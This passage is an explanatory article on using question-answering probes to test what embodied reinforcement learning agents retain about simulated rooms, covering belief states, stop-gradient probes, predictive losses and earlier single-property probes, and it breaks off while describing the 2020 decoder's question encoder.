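# Question-answering as a probe of what embodied agents learn about their surroundings

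## What it means to question an agent's internal state

An embodied agent is a learned system that acts in a physical or simulated space and perceives it from its own position, usually through a first-person camera. Examples include household robots and programs that steer a virtual body through a computer-generated room. The agent's internal state is a vector of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next and uses to choose its actions. This vector often has hundreds of entries, none of them labeled.

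Question-answering probing is a way to find out what an agent's internal state contains. A researcher trains a second network to answer English questions, such as "What shape is the blue object?", from that state. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) proposed the method for embodied agents in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. They trained the second network without letting its errors change the agent.

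Suppose an agent has visited every object in a furnished room and now faces a blank wall, with a red chair behind the agent. The current camera image doesn't show the chair, so only the agent's internal state could still encode that the chair is red rather than blue. Whether it does has to be tested, because the agent may have steered around the chair, or even earned a reward for reaching it, without retaining its colour.

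### Acting on partial views

Agents of this kind commonly learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters (the weights of its neural network) to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. It does this by computing a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the training objective. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. This procedure does not explicitly train the agent to recognise chairs or colours. Rewards encourage the network to register colour only if colour affects them.

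A camera shows only part of a room at a time. Researchers call this partial observability and usually model it as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state $s_t$, which includes the position of the agent and of every object, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on that state. The agent must therefore rely on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. Two histories can end in the same image of a wall and still call for different actions. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) accordingly defines a policy as a mapping from histories to actions.

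The T-Maze, one of the test environments, is close to the smallest possible problem of this kind. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where its first observation indicates whether a treasure lies up or down from the crossroads at the other end. It must then walk the length of the corridor and turn the right way. Reaching the treasure earns 4 points, and bumping into a wall loses 0.1. An agent that no longer remembers the first observation at the crossroads can only guess which way to turn.

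The history grows with every step, so a network needs some way to compress it. A recurrent neural network does this by computing a new state from the old state and the latest input:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and $u$ is a function that the network learns. A common design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), carries two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, and uses learned gates to control how much old content it keeps and how much new content it adds. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, decoded information from both vectors in LSTM agents, because both carry over to the next step. In the chair example, the LSTM received the frames that showed red, but whether its state still contains that information depends on all the later updates.

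### The belief state

There is a precise account of what a perfect memory would hold. The belief is the probability distribution over the possible true states of the environment, given the history. Bayes' rule gives its update after an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

$T$ is the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the new observation in $s'$. The sum uses the old belief and the action to predict the new state, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to candidate states that fit the new image. Turning to face a wall does not change the color of the furniture, so an exact belief would keep assigning the same high probability to a red chair while the chair was out of sight. The belief is also a sufficient statistic for control, so an agent that had it could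 discard the history and act just as well.

Computing the exact belief requires the probabilities $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent does not have, and is generally intractable in large environments even with them. Work on neural agents therefore uses the term more loosely. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, aim for a vector that encodes the belief, including the agent's uncertainty. Gregor and colleagues use "belief state" for any vector that holds everything in the agent's history that helps to predict future observations, and this is the sense that matters for probing. The colour of the chair belongs in such a state, since the agent might turn around. A complete archive of past frames would also qualify, but Gregor and colleagues want something compact from which information is easy to retrieve.

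An ordinary internal state may hold much less information than the exact belief. To measure the gap, Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the future reward of each action, then estimated the mutual information, in bits, between the hidden state and that belief. A T-Maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 non-terminal states, so under the best policy the belief carries $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits obtained the maximal return. Training on reward alone can therefore produce something close to a belief state when the task requires one.

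A follow-up experiment added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the treasure, along with noisy readings of them. As training went on, the hidden state carried more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the policy had become optimal. With four irrelevant variables, however, the state still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there is so much to record about a random drift. The colour of a chair that earns no reward is similarly irrelevant, although the comparison is loose because the colour never changes and a network could keep it without tracking anything. Still, the result gives a reason to expect that an agent with only a reward to learn from will lose such details. It is also part of the case for adding a predictive loss, an extra training objective that makes the state useful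 for predicting future observations.

Some designs make the agent's belief explicit. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque hidden state of a recurrent agent with a pair $(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\mu_t$ represents what the agent believes and $\Sigma_t$ represents how certain it is. An ordinary LSTM does not separate the two, and finding out what its state contains requires building a separate tool.

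### Probes and the stop-gradient

A probe is a separate network that learns to read a chosen piece of information from another network's activations (the numbers that network computes between input and output, including its internal state). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the name to simple classifiers that they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model, and insisted that the measurement must not influence the model. Reinforcement learning researchers usually judge a representation by the agent's score on some task. Guo and colleagues later called this black-box evaluation, and called the direct decoding of facts about the environment glass-box evaluation.

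*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the parts of a probing experiment: an original model, a representation that the model produces, a probe that maps the representation to a property, and a dataset that pairs inputs with the correct values of the property. For the chair, a researcher would run the agent through many randomly furnished rooms and record, at the end of each run, the internal state $h$ and the true colour $z$, which the simulator supplies. The probe receives $h$ and assigns a probability to each colour. Training reduces the probe's cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(z)$, which is small when the probe gives the true colour a high probability. The researcher then tests the probe on rooms that were not in its training data. With ten equally common colours, a blind guess is right 10% of the time, so an accuracy well above 10% is evidence that the state carries information about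 the colour.

A question-answering probe also takes a question $q$ as input, so the same network can return a colour, a shape or a number, depending on the question.

Training the probe could also change the agent if nothing prevented it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through every operation that contributed to it. Because the agent computed $h$, the gradients would reach the agent's weights, and training would change those weights to make colours easier to read off. The agent would begin to store the colour of chairs because of the questions, so a correct answer would no longer be evidence of what it would have stored without them.

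A stop-gradient prevents this. It is an operation that passes $h$ to the probe unchanged but treats it as a constant in the gradient calculation. Alain and Bengio point to a ready-made function for it in the TensorFlow software library, and note that managing the two sets of parameters separately has the same effect. With $\theta$ for the agent's parameters, $\phi$ for the probe's, $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the step sizes, training consists of two separate updates:

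$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta\, L_{\text{agent}}(\theta)$$

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\, \nabla_\phi\, L_{\text{answer}}\big(g_\phi(\mathrm{sg}[h_\theta], q),\, z\big)$$

$L_{\text{agent}}$ contains the agent's own objectives, which are reward and, where there is one, the predictive loss. The answer loss appears only in the second line. Without the block, it would also enter the first line, and the agent would be trained to answer questions. Das, Carnevale and colleagues deliberately trained one agent this way, as a reference point for how well an agent could do with that training.

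The block protects only the agent. The probe still learns from its own labelled examples, and how much that learning contributes to a correct answer is a separate question.

### Embodied Question Answering

A better-known line of work also asks agents questions in simulated rooms, but for a different purpose. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2018) defined a task in which an agent starts at a random place in a house and is asked a question such as "What color is the car?". The car is probably out of view, so the agent has to find it, stop, and answer. The planner that chooses the agent's movements takes the question as an input.

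The agent in the 2018 paper was trained in stages, so later descriptions of such agents as learning end to end, from pixels and words to movements and answers, are only roughly right. The navigator first learned to imitate shortest paths to the object, while a separate answering module learned from the frames along those paths. Reinforcement learning then refined the navigator while the answering module stayed frozen, with a reward of 5 for stopping and answering correctly and small rewards for getting closer to the object. The answering module used only the last five camera frames, so a correct answer is weak evidence of what the agent could remember once the car had gone out of sight.

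The agent in *IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) can also open things, and some questions require it to, such as whether there are apples in the fridge. The system has a planner that issues commands, several lower-level controllers, and a spatial memory. Gordon and colleagues trained the parts separately, then updated the whole model end to end. In one experiment, they gave the question only to the answering module and not to the planner. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 50% on whether an object exists and from 48.4% to 24.5% on counting, which is chance level for both. Gordon and colleagues explain that a planner that has not received the question has no reason to open the fridge.

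In a probe, the agent normally does not see the question. In Das, Carnevale and colleagues' experiment, the agent's recurrent core received the camera frame, its previous action and its previous reward, and the agent explored the room without regard to any question. A probe therefore tests what an agent has retained while doing something else, whereas Embodied Question Answering tests whether an agent can go and find the answer.

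### Knowing how and knowing that

Das, Carnevale and colleagues motivated their method with the old philosophical distinction between knowing that and knowing how. Knowing that, or propositional knowledge, is knowledge of facts; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of learning that Turin is in Italy. Someone who can play the piano or make a pie knows how to do it. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) brought the distinction under scrutiny in modern analytic philosophy. According to the encyclopedia, it overlaps with the distinction between procedural and declarative knowledge. Philosophers still dispute how fundamental the distinction is. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, dates the contemporary debate to a 2001 paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued against Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

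Das, Carnevale and colleagues distinguish skill from propositional knowledge, which they call "knowing what", to point out a gap in the evidence about what agents learn. Reinforcement learning clearly produces skills. If an agent learns to climb ladders and avoid snakes, its score will show that it can do so, but not whether its internal state represents that the ladders are brown or that five snakes are nearby.

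Here, an agent "knows" a fact about its surroundings if a separate decoder can recover that fact from its internal state. This does not imply that the agent understands the fact, is aware of it, or uses it. An agent could know in this sense that a chair is red even if none of its actions depend on the chair's color. Belinkov treats this gap between presence and use as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after or apart from the original model, so good accuracy shows a correlation between the representation and the property but does not guarantee that the property affects what the model does.

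Under this definition, what an agent knows also depends on what a decoder can extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could not recognise the lion from it in time to escape. When a probe fails to recover the colour of the chair, the state may lack that information or may hold it in a form the probe could not read.

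## One probe for each property: position, objects and maps, 2018–2019

Before anyone used question-answering to probe an embodied agent's internal state, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had trained probes on agents in simulated 3D worlds. Each probe predicted one kind of fact, such as the agent's position or a map of its surroundings.

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train agents to find goals in mazes. They divided each maze into 50 to 135 locations and trained a linear classifier to predict which one the agent was in from the activations of its last LSTM layer, without passing gradients back to the agent. In a small maze whose goal moved between episodes, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time for the best-scoring agent and about 51% of the time for an agent with a plain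 LSTM.

Higher scores usually went with more accurate position decoding, except in an I-shaped maze with nearly identical arms at opposite ends. Decoding was 87.8% accurate for the plain LSTM agent, which collected 203 points per test episode, but only 68.5% accurate for a more elaborate agent, which collected 252. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that a symmetric maze leads to a symmetric policy, which can ignore which of two matching arms the agent is in, and the score alone would not have revealed this.

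Other work from 2018 tested for other properties. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes separate decoders for an agent's position, its goal's position and the direction of the goal. The direction decoder was off by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 90 for random guesses. In *Learning Awareness Models* (2018), Amos, Dinh and colleagues used touch instead of vision. They trained a network to predict the 132 sensor readings of a simulated robotic hand as it grasped and released blocks, froze the network, and then trained "diagnostic models" to read the block's shape from the network's state. These models could still decode the shape when the hand was no longer touching the block, although the network had learned only to predict the hand's own sensor readings.

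### Two ways to learn from the future

Guo and colleagues and Gregor and colleagues took up this idea for agents that see, and compared predictive losses by what a probe could decode afterwards. Their losses begin in the same way. A second recurrent network $v$ starts from a copy of the agent's internal state $h_t$ and rolls it forward, receiving the actions that the agent went on to take but none of the images:

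$$\hat h_t^{\,0} = h_t, \qquad \hat h_t^{\,j+1} = v(\hat h_t^{\,j}, a_{t+j})$$

After $k$ steps, the rolled-forward state $\hat h_t^{\,k}$ must contain information about the frame the agent saw at time $t+k$. If the agent turned around in those steps, that frame shows the red chair. Since $v$ received no images, anything specific to this room must have come from $h_t$. The gradient of the prediction error flows back through $v$ to $h_t$, and then to the weights that computed $h_t$.

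Guo and colleagues based their use of actions on predictive state representations, an older theory that describes the state of an environment by a list of tests. Each test measures the probability of a certain sequence of observations, given a certain sequence of actions. With enough suitable tests, these probabilities determine the belief. A network that can predict what it would see after any series of movements therefore effectively has a belief state.

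Action-conditional contrastive predictive coding (CPC|A) is Guo and colleagues' variant of an existing method for learning representations. It does not predict the future frame itself. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, turns each frame into an embedding $e$, a vector of 512 numbers. A small classifier $D$ then receives the rolled-forward state and one embedding, and scores whether the two belong together. In training it sees the embedding of the true future frame, with the correct answer 1, and an embedding $e^-$ drawn at random from the same batch of training data, with the correct answer 0:

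$$L_{\text{CPC|A}} = -\log \sigma\big(D(\hat h_t^{\,k}, e_{t+k})\big) - \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(D(\hat h_t^{\,k}, e^-)\big)\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. For every time step, the algorithm draws $k$ at random between 1 and a fixed maximum. It then averages the losses over the batch and takes a gradient step.

It is possible to work out what a perfect classifier would compute. True and random embeddings are equally common in training, so for a given embedding $e$ the correct probability of "true" is $p^+(e)/(p^+(e)+p^-(e))$, where $p^+$ is the distribution of true future embeddings and $p^-$ that of random ones. Setting $\sigma(D)$ equal to this fraction gives

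$$D = \log \frac{p^+(e)}{p^-(e)}$$

Features that are as common in random frames as in the true future cancel out of the ratio. In practice, a classifier can also do well without learning the full ratio. If the random frame comes from a room with green walls and the agent's room has white ones, the classifier can tell the frames apart by wall colour alone, so the state doesn't need to encode the colour of the chair.

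SimCore predicts the pixels. In Gregor and colleagues' paper, the name refers to the roll-forward network, to which they attached a contrastive loss, a deterministic loss (which outputs one predicted image) or a generative loss. Das and colleagues later used the name for the generative version, which maximises the likelihood of the real future frames:

$$L_{\text{SimCore}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} \log p\big(o_{t+k} \mid \hat h_t^{\,k}\big)$$

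To limit the compute spent on generating images, the loss usually sums over only six random starting points in a stretch of experience and two future frames for each. Every pixel of those frames counts towards the loss, so the loss is higher when a state leads the model to predict a blue chair where the frame shows a red one, even if the room is easy to tell from others.

The distribution $p$ comes from ConvDRAW, an image generator that belongs to the family of variational autoencoders. During training, an encoder looks at the real future frame $o$ and describes it by a set of latent variables $y$, internal numbers from which a decoder $G$ paints the frame onto a canvas in eight rounds. A separate network, the prior, sees only the rolled-forward state and predicts what $y$ will be. Gregor and colleagues balanced the two parts with a procedure called GECO:

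$$\min_{\text{networks}}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \mathrm{KL}\big[q(y \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid \hat h_t^{\,k})\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|o - G(y)\|^2 - \kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prior's prediction $\pi$ is from the encoder's description $q$. The second term keeps the generated frame close to the real one. Its weight $\lambda$ grows while the squared error is above the threshold $\kappa$ and shrinks while it is below. The agent's memory $h_t$ affects the loss through the prior, so training can lower the first term by storing in $h_t$ whatever makes the future frame easier to predict. To simulate a future frame, the model draws $y$ from the prior and generates the frame from it.

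### Why predicting one step ahead is not enough

In principle, there is no need to look further than the next frame. Leaving out the actions, the probability of a whole future is a product of one-step predictions:

$$p(o_{t+1}, o_{t+2}, \ldots \mid h_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+2} \mid h_{t+1}) \cdots$$

A network that made each of these predictions perfectly would need a full belief state to do it. Gregor and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to get there. In a physically realistic world, the next frame is nearly a copy of the last few, shifted by the latest movement. Once a model has the last $m$ frames and actions, the memory from before them adds almost nothing:

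$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-m:t},\, a_{t-m:t},\, h_{t-m}) \approx p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-m:t},\, a_{t-m:t})$$

If changing $h_{t-m}$ hardly changes the loss $L$, the gradient $\nabla_{h_{t-m}} L$ is close to zero, and gradient descent has almost no signal for improving the memory. The approximation fails when something comes back into view. When the agent turns and the edge of the red chair enters the picture, information about the chair in the state would have made its appearance predictable. But such frames are rare, and each shows only a small part of the scene.

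Expressive image generators worsen this problem because they are hard to condition. A generator that is good at producing plausible frames may learn to ignore the state it receives, so that $p(o_{t+k} \mid \hat h_t^{\,k}) \approx p(o_{t+k})$ and the gradient vanishes again. Gregor and colleagues had this problem with several leading generators of the time. They found that a modified ConvDRAW worked well, and that it helped to feed the state into a separate prior network instead of directly into the decoder.

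Because the next frame gives a weak training signal, they use overshooting, which means training the model to predict several steps ahead. Amos and colleagues had used the term for training on multi-step predictions that start from every time step. The overshoot length is the largest number of steps between the state and the frame the model has to predict from it. If the agent turns around within 12 steps, the last frames before the turn contain little information about the frame at the end, so the model has to predict the chair from memory.

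Frames further ahead are also less certain, since the agent may turn towards a part of the room it has never seen. A generative model can spread its probability over several possible frames, whereas a deterministic model can predict only one. Gregor and colleagues therefore expected generative models to gain more from overshooting, and their experiments supported this.

### Positions, but not objects

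Guo and colleagues tested representations in four environments built on DeepMind Lab, a platform for first-person 3D tasks. The environments were a room with objects in fixed places, a room with objects in random places, a fixed maze with randomly placed objects, and hilly terrain where each episode's map, including the objects, was drawn from a finite set. The agent chose actions at random rather than learning how to act, and it repeated each action up to five times, so reward did not influence what its state encoded.

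Guo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each property, a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, and stopped its gradients from reaching the representation. One probe predicted the agent's current position on a coarse grid and which of four directions it faced. Another marked the positions and directions the agent had passed through, and a third marked the grid cells that contained uncollected objects. In these four environments, the probes also received the agent's starting position and direction, because some spaces look the same from opposite ends.

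The losses for CPC|A, predicting up to 1 or up to 30 steps ahead, show the difference between positions and objects. Lower losses are better, and the position columns are not comparable with the object columns.

| Environment | Position, 1 step | Position, 30 steps | Objects, 1 step | Objects, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, fixed objects | 0.689 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Room, random objects | 2.274 | 0.689 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
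| Maze, random objects | 0.638 | 0.182 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Terrain, finite set of maps | 3.348 | 1.589 | 0.312 | 0.139 |

Predicting more steps ahead greatly improved position decoding in every environment. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.182 in the maze corresponds to a typical probability of about 83% for the correct combination of cell and direction, out of 200. The terrain was harder, with a typical probability of about 20% for the correct combination out of 400. Simply predicting the pixels of the next frame gave better position decoding than CPC|A in the room with fixed objects (0.118) and about the same in the maze, but worse in the terrain (1.831), where the images were more complex. The weakness of one-step prediction was therefore clearer with the contrastive loss, which lets a network discard details that it would need to predict pixels.

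Predicting 30 steps ahead did not help the probe locate randomly placed objects. The other objectives did no better, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the representations held no information about where these objects were.

Guo and colleagues warn against reading the low object losses in the room with fixed objects as a success. If the objects are always in the same places, the probe can memorise those places during its own training and give the right answer whatever the state contains. A probe for the colour of the chair would have the same flaw if the chair were red in every room. All the objectives scored about equally well in the room with fixed objects, as one would expect if the probe had memorised the places. The terrain was an intermediate case. Guo and colleagues believe that the state identified which map the agent was on, and that the probe had learned where the objects are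 on each map. The drop from 0.312 to 0.139 would then reflect better recognition of the map rather than any record of the objects.

Because the probes returned probabilities rather than a single position, they also showed whether the state represented uncertainty. In a toy gridworld, where the agent saw only a square five cells wide around itself, the decoded probability was at first spread over much of the grid. It narrowed to three neighbouring cells when a wall came into view at step 32, and to one cell about 20 steps later. In a 3D version with two identical parallel hallways, the agent started in one of them at random and the probe did not receive the starting position. The decoded probability was split between the hallways until the agent could see out of the exit.

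### The teleport experiment

The states lacked information about objects, and Guo and colleagues suspected this was because objects made too little difference to what the agent would see next. An object takes up a few pixels, and once it is out of view, retaining information about it does little to improve predictions.

They tested this in two small square rooms. Each room had two different-looking objects in random places, and the agent started in a notch in the wall. In one room, the agent could not interact with the objects. In the other, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which abruptly changed everything it saw. The objects were equally visible in both rooms, but predicting the future required knowing where they were only in the second.

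The object-position loss for CPC|A fell by almost half, from 0.164 in the room without teleporting to 0.086 in the room with it. The loss also fell for next-frame prediction, from 0.148 to 0.108, and for contrastive prediction without actions, from 0.168 to 0.137. The larger drop for CPC|A makes sense because whether the agent is about to hit an object depends on where the agent is going as well as where the object is.

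Recorded episodes suggest that the change was in the agent's memory. Without teleporting, object positions appeared in the decoded map only while the objects were in view. With teleporting, they remained after the agent had turned and moved elsewhere. When the agent had seen only one of the two objects, the other's decoded position was still uncertain, but the map excluded places where the agent had looked and found nothing.

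Teleporting also makes a randomly moving agent spend more of its time near the notch, which could account for part of the difference in average loss but would not easily explain the persistence in the recordings. The experiment therefore supports the view that an agent trained with a predictive loss stores the facts that change its future observations enough to affect the loss. If so, a contrastive predictive loss may do little more than reward does to make an agent retain the colour of a chair that never affects anything else.

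### Maps of a random city

Gregor and colleagues probed for more complete information, the layout of the whole environment. They built Random City, a flat plane with a random number of coloured boxes as buildings. A hand-written policy moved the agent between randomly chosen places, so the internal state was again learned through prediction, without reinforcement learning. A one-layer network decoded the agent's position and orientation from this state, and a separate convolutional network decoded a map, an image of the city from above that the agent never received.

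With a well-trained state, each new building appeared on the decoded map when the agent first saw it and stayed there after it went out of view. The model used the same information in its simulations. When it simulated a turn, it generated the buildings that the agent was about to see.

The contrastive loss gave the most accurate position at every overshoot length but was poor at mapping, where the generative loss did best. The mean squared error between the decoded and real maps ranged from about 160 for the contrastive model with an overshoot length of 1 to about 117 for the generative model with an overshoot length of 12 and an added memory. Because these two models also differ in overshoot length and memory, the gap does not measure the effect of the loss alone. Across the full comparison, the generative models also gained more from longer overshoots than the deterministic and contrastive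 models did.

Gregor and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrastive result. Their contrastive model had to tell the true future frame from other frames of the same walk and from frames of other cities. An accurate sense of position helps with the first task, because frames from one walk differ mainly in where the agent was standing. The second task usually doesn't require a map, because the buildings' random colours and shapes make the cities easy to tell apart. The same two losses produced different results again in 2020, when Das and colleagues could decode answers to many questions from SimCore agents but few from CPC|A agents.

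#### What the memory held and what the decoder found

The best model's added memory was a Kanerva machine, a compressive store that merges new information with what it already contains. Gregor and colleagues also tried a slot-based memory, which saves a new vector at every time step and keeps every vector until the episode ends, but it gave worse maps than the Kanerva machine.

They thought the slot memory probably contained the information needed for the map, since it stores all past vectors, but that this information was hard to extract. Their decoder used the current state as a query to retrieve some of those vectors, and had to build the map from them and the LSTM's state. A poor map could therefore mean that the retrieval missed the relevant moments or that the decoder could not combine them. The probe could fail even when the information was in memory, unlike in the fixed-objects problem,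 where a probe could succeed without information in the state.

When Gregor and colleagues trained the agent's policy by reinforcement learning alongside its predictive model in DeepMind Lab, the quality of the decoded maps varied significantly during training. The policy's gradients may have disturbed the state, or the network may have kept changing how it stored the map faster than the decoder could adapt. In a larger, natural-looking terrain, where the agent collected yellow blocks, the decoder recovered an approximate map, but areas the agent had not seen for a while gradually faded from it.

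Better maps did not necessarily produce better behaviour. The generative loss helped agents learn the DeepMind Lab tasks from less experience, but longer overshoots improved map decoding without further increasing reward. Gregor and colleagues point out that these levels have permanent landmarks on the horizon, so an agent can find the goal without knowing the map. As in Mirowski and colleagues' I-shaped maze, the score and the decoded knowledge measured different things.

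### The price of a new property

Single-property probes remained in use after 2019, in part because they are easy to standardise. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced a public benchmark based on the approach of Gregor and colleagues, whose data and code had not been available to other researchers. The benchmark has one decoding task for maze walls and another for object positions. In the small mazes, a probe on the best model tested recovered 94.0% of the wall layout, compared with 84.1% for a probe given only the current view. In the large mazes the figures were 80.5% and 78.7%, so memory added very little. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) reports better results in the small mazes with a different memory architecture, but the large mazes remained difficult for every model.

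*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) combines a map decoder with a probe that acts, a second navigation agent that starts with the first agent's final memory and repeats the same journey. The second agent took more direct paths and, unlike the first agent, seldom followed walls, which is evidence that the memory held spatial information in a form useful for navigation. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) still trains a small probe for a single property, whether a simulated object is moving freely, colliding or hidden. It does not treat successful decoding alone as evidence that the model uses the information.

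Each of these probes tests only the property it was designed to test. Guo and colleagues needed separate networks for the agent's present position, its past positions and the objects, even though the first two are closely related. Each network needed its own labels from the simulator and a suitable form of output. The network for present position made one choice among all cells and directions, while the network for objects gave a separate yes or no for each cell. Gregor and colleagues needed a convolutional network for their map because the output was an image.

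In 2020, Das and colleagues identified the need for a separate probe for each property as a limitation of the earlier work. It creates extra work and restricts what researchers can find out, because they have to choose a property before they can look for it. A probe for the colour of the chair cannot return the colour of the table. If a room can contain fifty kinds of object, covering the colour of every kind would take fifty probes, or one with fifty sets of outputs. Covering every property of the form "the colour of a chair near a table" would take 2,450, one for each ordered pair of different kinds.

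## How the 2020 question-answering probe was built

Das, Carnevale and colleagues replaced such collections of probes with a single network that takes an agent's internal states and an English question as inputs. The agents explore a simulated room and do not need language to do so.

### The room and the reward

The room is L-shaped and runs in Unity, a video game engine. At the start of each episode, the environment places between 2 and 20 objects in the room, depending on the type of question. It draws each object's type from a list of 50, its colour from 10 and its size from three, all with equal probability, and gives the object a random position and angle. The types include furniture, toys and small household items, such as bed, wardrobe, teddy, grinder and tape dispenser. Colour does not depend on type, so a bathtub is as likely to be magenta as white, and a decoder cannot infer an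 object's colour from its type.

Das and colleagues call the object types "shapes", so the answer to "What shape is the green object?" is a word like "bed" or "car", not "round" or "square".

The agent sees the room as a first-person colour image of 96 by 72 pixels. Each episode lasts 30 seconds at 30 steps per second, or 900 steps. The paper's appendix lists 26 actions, including moving, looking around, and grabbing, spinning or pushing objects, but the conference slides by Das and colleagues list only the eight for moving and looking.

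The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it visits an object for the first time. Once it has visited every object, all the rewards become available again, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. To keep collecting rewards, the agent must keep touring the whole room.

Das and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of predictive losses independently of any particular goal, so they looked for a task that would make the agent explore its whole environment without otherwise favouring any kind of knowledge. Training the agent to follow instructions such as "go to the red chair" would have given it a reason to represent colours and the words for them, and a correct answer about the chair could then have come from that training rather than from the predictive losses. In the exploration task, a red chair and a blue glass earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no direct reason to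 record the colour of either.

An agent that never turned the corner of the L-shaped room could not know what was behind it, so its failure to answer questions about that area would not be evidence about its memory. High reward on this task shows that the agent has visited every object more than once and has had the chance to see what it needs to answer.

The task is not perfectly neutral. Each object gives a reward only once per round, so an agent that keeps track of which objects it has visited can collect rewards faster. This may encourage it to remember places, but it doesn't need to remember the objects' colours.

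### The agent that the probe reads

All the agents have the same core. A convolutional network turns each camera frame into 500 numbers. These numbers, along with codes for the agent's previous action and previous reward, go into an LSTM with two layers of 256 units. Each layer has a hidden vector and a cell vector, so the LSTM's internal state is 1,024 numbers. Two small networks use the LSTM's output, one to choose the next action and one to estimate future reward.

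Many copies of the agent collect experience in parallel, and a central learner updates the weights from 50-step segments, each covering less than two seconds of simulated time. A single gradient therefore cannot link seeing a green bed to something that happens ten seconds later. Any longer memory has to come from ways of storing information that the network learned over these short segments.

In the predictive agents, the roll-forward network has the same architecture as the core and runs for up to 16 steps, or about half a second. The learning rate is 0.0001. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

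### Nine types of question

A program generates the questions by filling in nine templates. The table below lists the number of question-answer pairs, counting each possible question once for each answer it can have. For instance, 50 object types and 10 colours give 500 pairs such as "What is the color of the chair?" and "red".

| Type | Example | Possible pairs | What the agent must have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
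| Attribute: colour | What is the color of the chair? | 500 | The object, in one frame |
| Attribute: shape | What shape is the green object? | 500 | The object, in one frame |
| Count by shape | How many chairs are there? | 200 | The whole room |
| Count by colour | How many blue objects are there? | 40 | The whole room |
| Existence | Is there a cushion? | 100 | One frame for "yes", the whole room for "no" |
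| Comparison by colour | Are there the same number of red objects as blue objects? | 180 | The whole room |
| Comparison by shape | Are there the same number of tables as chairs? | 4,900 | The whole room |
| Nearness: colour | What is the color of the cushion near the bed? | 24,500 | Both objects, often in one frame |
| Nearness: shape | What is the red object near the bed? | 25,000 | Both objects, often in one frame |

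The last column describes the evidence an answer requires, not how long the agent must retain it. One good look at the green bed is enough to identify it, but the agent may have taken that look long before the question is scored. Counting also requires combining views. If the agent passes the same blue book three times and a blue chair once, its state must support the answer "two" rather than "four".

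The program needs exactly one correct answer to each question. This approach comes from *CLEVR* (2016), a set of questions about images of simple solids. Each question corresponds to a small program that runs on a full description of the scene. One building block of these programs checks that a set contains exactly one object and rejects the question as ill-posed if it does not. *Embodied Question Answering* uses the same check for houses, because a question about the room that contains the air conditioner has no single answer if the house has two air conditioners.

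For "What shape is the green object?", a program of this kind would find all the green objects, check that there is only one, and look up its type. Das and colleagues generate attribute questions only for unambiguous combinations of shape and colour. For "What is the color of the cushion near the bed?", the environment checks that only one cushion is close to the bed and rearranges the objects if there are more. The program computes the correct answer with access to the whole room, while the agent has only its sequence of partial views.

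### From a question to an answer

For example, the only green object in a room might be a bed, and the agent might end the episode facing a wall with the bed behind it. The decoder then receives the agent's internal state at that moment and the question "What shape is the green object?"

It first has to turn the question into numbers. The decoder splits the text into six words and looks up a vector of 32 numbers for each. These word embeddings start without meaning, and the decoder learns them from its own training examples. A small LSTM with 64 units then reads the embeddings in order. It always runs for 15 steps, the maximum length of a question, and the decoder adds up its hidden states from all 15:

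$$r_i = \mathrm{LSTM}_{\text{text}}(r_{i-1},\, E[w_i]), \qquad c_q = \sum_{i=1}^{15} r_i$$

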